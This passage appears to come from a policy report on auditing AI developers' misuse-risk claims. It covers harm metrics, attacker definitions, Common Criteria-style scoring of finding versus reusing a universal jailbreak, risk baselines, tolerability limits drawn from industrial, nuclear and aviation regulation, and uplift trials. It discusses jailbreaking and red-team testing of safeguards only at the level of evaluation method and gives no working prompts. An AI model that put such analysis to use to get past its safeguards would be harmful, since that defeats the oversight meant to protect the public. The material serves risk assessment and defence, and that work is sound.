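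The claim should give harm as an absolute quantity, such as deaths or dollars per year, because percentages can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) uses the example of heart attacks, which kill far more people than sharks do, so a 5% rise in both would add far more deaths from heart attacks. The parties also have to agree on what to count. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for global damage from cybercrime (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). This estimate includes spending on defence but excludes stolen intellectual property. The FBI counts only the losses that people report to it, and recorded $16.6 billion in 2024. If a model increased cybercrime by 1%, the added harm would be $5 billion a year using the global estimate, but $166 million using the FBI's count.

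The period covered by the claim needs start and end dates, and a rule for delayed harm. Someone could get help from a model in March and carry out an attack a year later, after the certificate had expired. Counting harm by the date of the help would keep this case within the claim. The period also depends on how long the evidence stays valid. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues forecasts risk only one month ahead and keeps testing throughout, because somebody may find a better jailbreak at any time. A six-month certificate therefore has to require continued testing.

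### Who the attacker is

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience relevant to the type of harm and less than $30,000 to spend. They define a misuse attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm through the given pathway. An auditor can apply these definitions, for example by giving red-team members the same budget.

The definition of a novice covers only experience with the attack itself, such as knowledge of microbiology, so a skilled jailbreaker who knows no microbiology would count as a novice. Clymer and colleagues require the red team to be more competent, on average, than the novices it stands in for, but a few of those novices could be better than anyone on the team. The claim should therefore state separately how skilled the attackers are at getting past safeguards.

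Anthropic's policy describes stronger attackers as well.

| Attacker | Skill | Resources | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Little or no relevant experience | Under $30,000; acts alone | Clymer and colleagues |
| Person or group with basic training | For example, an undergraduate science degree | Not specified | Anthropic |
| Well-resourced team | Recent PhDs from leading programmes | Millions of dollars | Anthropic |
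| State-backed team | Not specified | Backing of a leading state | Anthropic |

A group with $200,000 and one experienced microbiologist falls between these definitions. It could also be more dangerous than a novice and require different tests. A novice needs help at most steps, which gives the safeguards many chances to block the misuse, but an expert may be missing only one piece of information, which a narrow jailbreak could supply. A state may be able to steal the weights or train its own model, and then the safeguards on a commercial product matter much less.

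The two-week minimum excludes other serious cases. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice cannot succeed in less time, and they accept that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. One request might cause such harm if it produces a working attack on widely used software. The developer in their safety case gives itself a month to respond to rising risk, which would be far too slow for such an attack. The minimum may also become obsolete as models improve. If an AI agent can do in an afternoon what used to take a novice three weeks, the work no longer counts as an attempt, even though the attack has become easier.

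A developer could make almost any claim true by excluding enough attackers from it. To prevent this, the auditor should publish a reason for each exclusion and refuse to certify a claim that excludes the attackers responsible for most of the risk.

### Safes and minutes

Some industries have long certified products that a determined attacker can defeat. The US testing company UL (2009) classifies burglary-resistant safes by the tools used in the attack, how long it lasts and which parts of the safe are attacked. Testers attack a TL-15 safe with tools for 15 minutes, and only at the door and front face. They attack a TXTL-60X6 safe for 60 minutes, using torches and explosives as well as tools, and target the body as well as the door.

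For a TL-15 rating, two skilled testers try to open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches with tools from a set list, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. The testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and may take the safe apart beforehand, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store. Testers count only the time a tool is touching the safe. A real burglary takes much longer, the store notes, because burglars stop, start and change tools.

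UL rates a safe by how many minutes it resists a break-in, which a buyer can compare with the time a guard would take to arrive. It does not promise that nobody can break in. An AI auditor could similarly report how many hours a skilled red team needed to get past the safeguards, and with what tools and inside knowledge. A certificate for a public app would give no assurance about the API, just as UL's TL-15 rating gives none against a thief who cuts through the back of the safe.

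### Scoring a jailbreak

Evaluators under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smartcards, estimate the "attack potential" that a successful attack would require. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM*, from a European project on secure software, lists the five factors they score: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. Evaluators look for attacks up to a stated level of difficulty and are not expected to test for harder ones. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) discusses the weaknesses beyond that level under the heading "residual vulnerabilities".

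Suppose a jailbreak specialist and a microbiologist spend seven months finding a universal jailbreak. They use public information, accounts that anyone can open and an ordinary computer. They post the prompt online, where a person with no relevant skills finds it and spends a few days adapting it. The table below scores both attacks on the general Common Criteria scale, whose lowest and highest values appear in slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips.

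| Factor | Finding the jailbreak | Using a published copy |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than six months: 19 | Less than a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Experts in several fields: 8 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 27 | 1 |

On this scale, an attack that scores 25 or more is beyond an attacker with "high" potential, the strongest grade. If this were the easiest attack on the model, an auditor who scored only its discovery would give the model the best rating. But repeating the attack with a prompt found online scores only one point. Identity checks and account bans could raise both scores by narrowing the window of opportunity, which counts for up to 10 points.

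The smartcard industry has faced a version of this problem. The general Common Criteria method does not distinguish between finding an attack and repeating it. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), draft guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, tells evaluators to score them separately, because an attack becomes easier once somebody publishes a script for it. An attack that takes more than four months to find can score 6 points for time, while repeating it in under an hour scores none. But evaluators then add the two scores, so a difficult discovery still raises the total.

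Adding the scores is more reasonable for smartcards than for AI. Repeating an attack on a smartcard often requires the card itself, some equipment and some skill, whereas a jailbreak is text that anyone can copy for free and use from anywhere. Its nearest equivalent in ENISA's guidance is a secret master key that all the cards share. Once an attacker has extracted that key, evaluators may award no points for the difficulty of repeating the attack.

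An AI developer can fix its whole service at once, whereas smartcards often can't be updated, as GlobalPlatform observes. The harm a published jailbreak does therefore depends on how long it keeps working. A claim about AI should give separate measures, not a single combined score, of how hard it is to find a new jailbreak, how hard it is to obtain an existing one, and how long the developer takes to fix it. Clymer and colleagues account for the difficulty of obtaining existing jailbreaks by letting the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets.

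### The dispute over the baseline

Developers disagree about what to measure the added risk against. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two options. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

With a post-AI baseline, every developer can pass while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose that biological attacks would cause 100 expected deaths a year without AI, and that the criterion allows a model to add up to 10. One developer's model raises the figure to 109 and passes. A rival's slightly more helpful model raises it to 118 and also passes, because it adds only 9 to the new baseline. Measured against the original 100, it would have added 18 and failed. After ten models that each add 9, the figure is 190, and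 every developer has a valid certificate.

Total misuse risk can be high even when no single model adds to it. If two models are equally useful to attackers, who can switch freely between them, withdrawing one does not reduce the risk. Each developer can then truthfully say that its model adds no risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the case of a worker who worked in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that its precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some countries would hold them all liable.

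Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described that framework as the foundation of its approach.

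These comparisons are hard to check, since a developer seldom knows exactly what a rival's model can do or how well the rival protects it. Williams and colleagues argue that a developer can weaken its safeguards to match a rival's without changing the level of misuse only if attackers already know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. They doubt that all three conditions usually hold. They also warn of a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for everyone else. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the possibility that companies will behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to.

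A pre-AI baseline holds a developer responsible for abilities that people can get elsewhere. Suppose a free open-weight model already answers certain questions as well as a new commercial one. Compared with a world without AI, the commercial model helps attackers considerably with those questions, so its developer may have to block them to be certified. That would take the answers away from legitimate users without stopping attackers, who could download the free model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses similar reasoning to conclude that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to developers comparing each open-weight release with their own previous one, because the risk could grow with every release.

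Developers also define the baseline differently, and some thresholds have no baseline. For one of its biological and chemical weapons thresholds, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks used a world "without generative AI", while OpenAI's cyber thresholds specified no baseline.

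An auditor can report the risk against both baselines, but should apply the acceptance criterion to the pre-AI one, because it doesn't shift whenever a company releases a model. The post-AI figure would show whether blocking this model would make much difference. The post-AI baseline should include only tools that attackers can readily get and nobody can withdraw, such as published research and open-weight models. It should exclude a known jailbreak of a rival's service, since the rival may soon fix it. If a model fails only because it gives help that open-weight models already provide, the auditor should refuse the certificate and report that the model adds little to the existing danger. Anthropic has accepted a similar principle for its own risk reports, promising to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its models add relatively little to the total.

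### A bad claim rewritten

"Our model is safe from misuse" could become the following claim about an invented Model A, in which L stands for the limit that the parties set before they see the evidence:

> Help that people get from Model A, version 3, between 1 January and 30 June 2027 will add fewer than L expected deaths a year from biological attacks, compared with a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. The claim covers help through the public app and the API. It covers individuals with at most an undergraduate degree in biology and less than $30,000, however good they are at jailbreaking and however long they spend, including when they use jailbreaks that other people have found or sold. It assumes that the safeguards in the annex remain in operation and that the developer fixes any published universal jailbreak within 72 hours. It does not cover specialists, organised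 groups, states or anyone with stolen weights.

An auditor might reject this claim after testers with biology degrees bought a jailbreak for $500 and got nearly all the help the model would give without safeguards. If the developer took five days to fix a published universal jailbreak, one of the claim's assumptions would be false, even if nobody had used the jailbreak to cause harm. Since L limits an expected value, a single attack would not automatically refute the claim, but investigators might learn from it that attacks were easier or more frequent than the auditor had estimated. A jailbreak that only an experienced virologist could exploit would not refute the claim. A health ministry worried about such experts can see from the last sentence that it needs other protection against them.

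## Setting the level of risk to accept

The claim about Model A does not set a value for L, its acceptance criterion, and no test of the model can determine one. A red team can help estimate how much danger the model adds, but the acceptable amount depends on what people will tolerate in exchange for the model's benefits.

### Who should decide

Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and a pioneer of risk analysis, held that technologists should estimate the size of a risk and let democratic institutions decide whether to tolerate it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, apply this to AI and accuse companies and safety organisations of choosing risk tolerances that the public should choose. Their subject is military AI, but the argument is at least as strong for misuse, since many of the people an attack might kill have never used the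 model or agreed to its terms.

Britain divided the work this way at Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed expert reports on the danger to people living near the installations, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, later turned that judgement into a general criterion, as its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains.

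In British practice, the company that creates the risk also has a role. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how this "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. That works when a regulator has set an outer limit, because otherwise an AI developer would be accepting risk on behalf of other people while earning revenue from the system that creates it.

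The auditor has even less standing to choose the limit. Nobody elected it, and it might offer lenient limits to win clients. It should still advise on the limit's wording, because a limit that no evidence could test is useless. It will also have to make some value judgements, such as how cautious an estimate to use where data are missing. It should list these in its opinion so that a public body can overrule them.

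### Britain's limits for industrial risk

HSE sorts risks into three bands. It treats risks in the top band as unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. People tolerate risks in the middle band for the benefits, provided the operator keeps those risks as low as reasonably practicable. Risks in the bottom band are "broadly acceptable", and HSE does not usually ask for further reductions.

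The top band covers yearly risks of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. The bottom band covers risks below 1 in a million for both groups. Starr had proposed the same 1 in 10,000 as an upper limit for nuclear power, and Ziosi and colleagues report that the UK nuclear industry uses 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million today. HSE calls its figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, for example, the yearly risk for a British construction worker was about 1 in 21,000.

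An activity that poses little risk to each person can still kill many people at once, so HSE has a separate test for large accidents. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if accidents killing 50 or more people are estimated to happen more than once every 5,000 years.

This test can be converted into expected deaths. Fifty deaths once in 5,000 years is 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01 deaths a year. But a site can have accidents of many sizes, and inspectors needed limits for those too. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document on chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn, lowered the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. Accidents killing 500 or more could therefore happen once in 50,000 years. In general, accidents killing N or more people could happen 0.01/N times a year. Adding these frequencies for every N gives the expected deaths,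 because an accident that kills three people counts once at N = 1, once at N = 2 and once at N = 3. For accidents of up to 1,000 deaths, the sum is:

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075 deaths a year

The guidance sets the limit at 75,000 deaths per million years, so a site exactly at the limit would cause one death every 13 years on average.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, the operator must stay below the upper limit and also keep reducing the risk until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the risk and the money, time and trouble needed to avert it.

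The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no formula for deciding when a precaution's cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. As a starting point, its nuclear inspectors used a cost-to-benefit ratio of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they used 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. An operator whose plant posed a high risk to the public would therefore have to buy a precaution that cost eight times the value of the harm it prevented. HSE does not let operators rely on this calculation alone, or use it to justify departing from established good practice.

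Feakins and colleagues recommend the same principle for frontier AI. They think it avoids a problem with catastrophic risks, which is that the harm from ending human civilisation seems infinite, so no model with even a negligible chance of causing it could ever pass. The principle alone does not solve this problem, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. The parties also have to express the harm in finite units, such as deaths a year.

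Another obstacle is that HSE starts from good practice, but AI has few agreed standards. Feakins and colleagues count the lack of specific safety requirements among the biggest problems for AI safety cases. Comparisons between developers, such as FAR.AI's comparison of jailbreak costs, can partly fill this gap. The developer of the model that was cheapest to jailbreak would find it hard to argue that it had done everything practicable.

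### Reactors and aircraft

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted two goals that limit the risk from reactors relative to risks people already face. The first is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average nearby resident's existing risk of accidental death. The second applies the same percentage to deaths from cancer. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal allowed a reactor to add about 5 in 10 million.

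These are the regulator's policy goals, and a plant cannot show that it meets them by counting deaths when none have occurred. Engineers therefore calculate substitute measures, mainly whether severe damage to the reactor core would occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation and whether a large early release of radiation would occur less than once in 100,000 years.

Aviation regulators set a limit on the total rate of catastrophic system failures and divide it among the possible failures. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems. The regulators therefore set the limit for all such failures together at one per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could each destroy it, so they allowed each one to occur once per billion flight hours.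 They also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.

The target only helps if the failure is assigned to the right severity category. Boeing rated a malfunction of the 737 MAX's flight-control software below "catastrophic", so the strictest target did not apply to it. An AI developer could similarly weaken a criterion by classifying a plausible attack as less than severe.

### From one site to a worldwide service

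HSE's test for large accidents applies to one site at a time. Britain has had about 1,400 major hazard sites. If every one had been exactly at the limit, the country could have expected an accident with at least 50 deaths every three and a half years. The limit is tolerable nationally because most sites are well below it.

An AI service has no site boundary. If a regulator treated the whole service as one site, the limit would be 0.075 expected deaths a year across the world. If it used HSE's limit for individuals, an annual risk of 1 in a million for each of 8 billion people would be "broadly acceptable", even though that amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year. The two results differ by a factor of more than 100,000. HSE warns that its large-accident test may not be valid for other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

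One reason to set a strict limit is that failures of an AI service are connected. A published universal jailbreak helps every attacker on the service at once, whereas an explosion at one chemical plant does not usually make explosions elsewhere more likely.

A public body could apply aviation's method to AI, though not its figures. It would decide how much harm from AI misuse to tolerate in total, then divide that amount among types of attack and among models. If it tolerated 10 expected deaths a year from AI-assisted biological attacks and reserved half for uncertified models, ten certified models could each add 0.5 expected deaths a year. The shares would be rough, since attackers can switch models or combine them. But they would stop the total from growing with each new certificate, provided the body reduced each share as the number of certified models grew. No authority can set a limit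 for the whole world, but a national one could set a limit on deaths among its own residents.

### What developers have published

Ziosi and colleagues observe that AI developers mostly express acceptance criteria as capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must act. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared how three companies word these thresholds. The table summarises their comparison and adds a later change by Anthropic.

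| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Upper: can stand in for world-leading specialists in developing novel weapons | None; version 3.0 of its policy dropped the category |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the laboratory work itself | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided |
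| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at the same scale |

Crossing one of these thresholds typically requires the developer to add safeguards. The thresholds do not specify how much risk may remain afterwards, which an auditor would need to know. Google DeepMind comes closest because it refers to expected harm, but its term "severe" could mean a hundred deaths or a million.

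The wording has also proved hard to apply. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the lower biological threshold, and conceded that the upper one, read literally, already applied to "many models". Anthropic revised the upper threshold in May. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the new test, which requires a model to replace top specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, and notes that Anthropic called the change a clarification. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months. A certificate that refers to a developer's policy should therefore specify the version.

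The missing cyber threshold made a difference in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI applied the safeguards that its "High" level required. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts without triggering any formal threshold. Anthropic does use cyber safeguards, such as Fable 5's classifiers, but outsiders had no published rule for checking its decision about Mythos Preview.

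### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to set criteria for accepting risk, but it lets them choose the level and gives no figure for acceptable deaths or losses. For each major risk, signatories must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They may add estimates of risk. They must also justify how the tiers show that the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for error and change. If the risk is unacceptable, they may not simply go ahead.

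California and New York define catastrophic risk with the same 50-casualty and $1 billion figures as Illinois. These definitions resemble HSE's test for large accidents, but HSE's test also includes a frequency. A company can use the state definitions to determine which disasters to plan for, but not whether a one-in-a-hundred chance of such a disaster each year is too high. California can fine a developer for violating the developer's own framework, as Anterola and colleagues point out, but the state sets no common risk limit for developers.

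### A proposed common measure

Anterola and colleagues tried to put the companies' different thresholds on a single scale in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm per success (h). They do this with and without the AI model, subtract, and add up the differences:

added harm = sum over attack types of (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

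For cybercrime, they divide an estimated worldwide loss of $500 billion a year among ten types of attack, from phishing to strikes on national infrastructure. They then estimate what a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add. For phishing, they start with 80 million attempts a year and assume that AI adds 20% more. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed at $10,000 each, the added harm is $19.2 billion. All ten types together come to $67.9 billion for a model on a public API. The total then depends on who can use the model:

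| Access to the model | Added harm per year, central estimate | Range if the $500 billion is really $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| API with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Developer's staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

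Safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public API gives them to bring the public figure down to $1 billion, and to 0.74% to bring it down to $500 million. An auditor could use such percentages as targets. Anterola and colleagues suggest that auditors measure how often false identities pass the checks, how often jailbreaks work and how often monitoring misses abuse.

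Most of the inputs are assumptions, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. The $500 billion comes from other research, and the 60% success rate for attacks on large companies comes from the simulated network. They chose the split among the ten types to add up to $500 billion. The extra attempts and the access factors are their own judgements. In their model, safety filters cut the harm by a little under half, but a single factor cannot describe filters whose strength varies so much between developers.

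Two of their estimates for the same kind of company attack differ by a factor of seven. The simulated network gives a 60% chance of success, while multiplying each stage's chance of success from an earlier study gives 8.4%. The phishing calculation also counts only extra attempts. If the 80 million existing attempts succeeded 12% of the time too, instead of the baseline 10%, the total would rise by another $16 billion.

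The $1 billion benchmark has a different weakness. Anterola and colleagues took it from state laws that refer to a single incident, but used it as a rough reference for a yearly total made up mostly of small frauds. No legislature has decided that $1 billion a year of added cybercrime is acceptable. A goal modeled on the nuclear one, set at 0.1% of existing losses, would be $500 million, but someone would have to choose that goal too.

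Under the proposed rule for cyber risk, a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget, regardless of the dollar figures. To avoid reacting to a fluke, the rule would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval chosen, one lucky success would still trigger it. The rule is easy to check, but it is another capability threshold and does not define how much risk is tolerated.

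### Why biology has no figure yet

Anterola and colleagues declined to give a number for biological attacks. Cybercrime produces victims, breach reports and insurance claims, so researchers can correct a bad estimate. There have been almost no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete modern attack, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three numbers, but nobody can check the estimates against events.

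The structure of an attack adds to the uncertainty. Anterola and colleagues divide it into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of passing each. If a planner already had a 50% chance of passing the first stage, perfect AI advice on that stage could at most double the chance that the whole attack succeeds. This limit is reassuring as long as the practical stages remain hard. But some of those stages can be passed by several routes, so they block fewer attacks than they appear to, and laboratory automation may make them easier over time.

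Existing tests do not settle how much risk to accept. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that covered the whole attack, that several organisations had validated and that current models had not already mastered, but found none. They instead describe a future threshold, for which experts would estimate AI's effect on each difficult stage of the attack and a simulation would combine their uncertainties. The threshold would be crossed if the cautious end of the results showed, for instance, a doubling of the attack's chance of success. This is a ratio, so a public body would still have to say how many expected deaths it would tolerate.

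### The dispute over numerical limits

Supporters of numerical limits argue that vague ones let developers decide for themselves whether they have complied. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. A company that states no tolerance still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily examine it. A published figure would also make it obvious when a company relaxed its standards, which matters because companies watch each other. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* praises the greater openness of Anthropic's rewritten policy but raises the concern that other companies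 will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" point to the right danger but are too imprecise to enforce consistently. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explains how to move from such descriptions to quantitative models, so that people can trace how a risk estimate was reached.

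Critics reply that the numbers would be falsely precise. The cyber estimates differ sevenfold, which supports this objection, and the biological evidence is weaker still. A developer could also adjust its assumptions until its estimated risk fell within the limit. Numerical targets are contentious even in industries with decades of accident data. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how engineers use targets like HSE's.

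These objections are reasons not to trust an estimate too much, but a verbal threshold is just as uncertain to apply. Anthropic could not say with confidence whether its models passed a threshold written entirely in words. A number at least gives people something definite to dispute. The engineers at Brumadinho signed despite the usual minimum safety factor, but investigators could later use that number to see how far below it they had gone.

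The parties can reduce the danger of false precision by agreeing how certain the auditor must be. Suppose the limit L is one death a year, and the auditor's best estimate is 0.3, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 4. The model passes if the auditor compares the best estimate with L, but fails if the auditor uses the top of the range. For a harm as severe as a biological attack, the top of the range is the better choice, even though a developer could then fail because the evidence is poor.

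Where the range is so wide that readers learn almost nothing from it, the limit needs measurable substitutes, like those nuclear engineers use. For biological misuse, these could be a minimum time for an attacker to get a given number of harmful requests past the safeguards, and a maximum time for fixing a published jailbreak. The developer would have to explain why meeting these substitutes should keep the risk below L. The auditor could then check precisely whether the developer meets them, and describe the link to L as a judgement.

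### Benefits lost to blocking

A risk limit that counts only harm gives developers an incentive to make their models refuse whole subjects. The UK's Health and Safety Executive counts lost convenience and choice among the drawbacks of a safety measure, and recognises that removing one danger can increase another. Electricity, for example, kills people every year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines.

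Anterola and colleagues leave such benefits out of their cyber estimate. If defenders' use of AI prevented a quarter of the added harm from the most common attacks, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $55.5 billion. If it prevented three quarters, the total would be $30.7 billion. The auditor should deduct this benefit, because it reduces the same harm that the criterion limits, but only where there is evidence that defenders use the model this way. Over-blocking makes the deduction smaller, because defenders cannot use the model to repair anything when it refuses their requests.

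Other benefits, such as faster programming or better medical research, should not offset deaths above the limit. The people who enjoy them are often not the people at risk, and HSE's upper limit exists to protect individuals from being put at high risk for other people's benefit. Below the limit, these benefits belong in the comparison of costs and risks. Suppose a stricter classifier would prevent $2 million of expected harm a year but cost legitimate users $5 million in lost work, or 2.5 times the benefit. The developer could keep its current classifier under HSE's factor of 2 for low public risks, but would have to adopt the stricter one under the factor of 10 for high risks.

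The body that sets L should see this trade-off before it decides. It could ask developers to report the estimated harm and the share of legitimate requests blocked at several classifier settings. A slightly lower limit might block few additional legitimate requests, or it might block most of those about biology.

### When no authority has set a limit

The first auditors will have to work without an official limit. They can ask the developer to choose one, in deaths or dollars a year, and to publish it with reasons before testing starts. The audit opinion should then say only that the risk is below the developer's chosen limit, not that the risk is acceptable. To help readers judge the limit, auditors can compare it with other figures, such as HSE's 0.075 deaths a year for one industrial site, and explain why the comparison is imperfect.

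The auditor should decline the work if the developer will not commit to a numerical risk limit, or wants to change it after seeing the results. It should also decline if the limit is so high that no plausible result could exceed it. A developer that tolerated 10,000 expected deaths a year could probably get a favourable opinion for almost any model, and some buyers would rely on the auditor's signature without checking the limit.

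## Judging the evidence on uplift

Once the parties agree on the limit, they examine the evidence, starting with uplift. The most direct evidence comes from an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with an AI model and others attempt it without one. The difference between their results estimates how much the model helps.

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so trials use safer tasks that need similar skills. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) say researchers should show that results on a substitute task predict results on similar tasks before anyone relies on it.

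### How a trial works and what to check

Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, so the groups start out alike on average, and give only one group access to the model. Both groups get the same task, time and other equipment. Graders then score the results without knowing who had the model.

The participants should resemble the attackers in the claim. The claim about Model A covers people with up to an undergraduate degree in biology, so auditors might learn little about them from a trial of literature graduates. Participants also need to be good at using AI, since a determined attacker could spend months learning to use it.

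The control group should have the tools available in the baseline. For a pre-AI baseline, that means the internet but no AI, not even the AI summaries in search results. If some of the control group secretly use AI, the trial will probably understate the uplift. A trial that gives the control group last year's model measures only the improvement since last year.

Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. If the model does as well alone as with a person, the developer cannot count on novices' lack of skill to keep the risk low.

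The safeguards should normally be off during uplift tests, because the red team tests them separately. With the safeguards on, a low result may only mean that the model refused often, and a new jailbreak could suddenly make the result obsolete.

The auditor should also examine what the researchers counted as success. An expert's rating of a written plan is much weaker evidence than a finished laboratory product. Researchers should register the main outcome and the analysis before the trial starts, so that they can't later pick whichever of many results suits them. The auditor should compare the registration with the final report and ask about every change.

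*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests checking whether a trial's conclusion fits into one sentence that states who took part, what AI access they had, how large the effect was (with its uncertainty interval), what the comparison was and how long the trial lasted. "AI gives novices little help with biology" fails this check.

### The Active Site trial

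*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial. The team ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 for the research organisation Active Site. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, while the other 76 had the internet with AI blocked. Everyone worked without instruction in 39 four-hour sessions.

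The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

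Other results leaned towards AI. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they did so about six days earlier. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Because so few people had finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

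The two intervals happen to have the same upper end, but they measure different things. The 1.42 applies to a single task of this kind, whereas an attacker has to complete several. It also comes from an analysis the researchers designed after seeing the problem with their main one, so it deserves less weight than a planned result.

The auditor also has to consider how the trial's conditions may have biased the result. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. More skilled users might have gained more from AI. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so the completion rates in both groups may be higher than they would be outside the trial.

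Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began but registered the detailed analysis plan only after the start. After the trial ended, they relaxed the success criterion for producing a virus. They made both decisions before learning who had been in which group, so they could not have made them to favour either result. An auditor should expect this level of disclosure from developers.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

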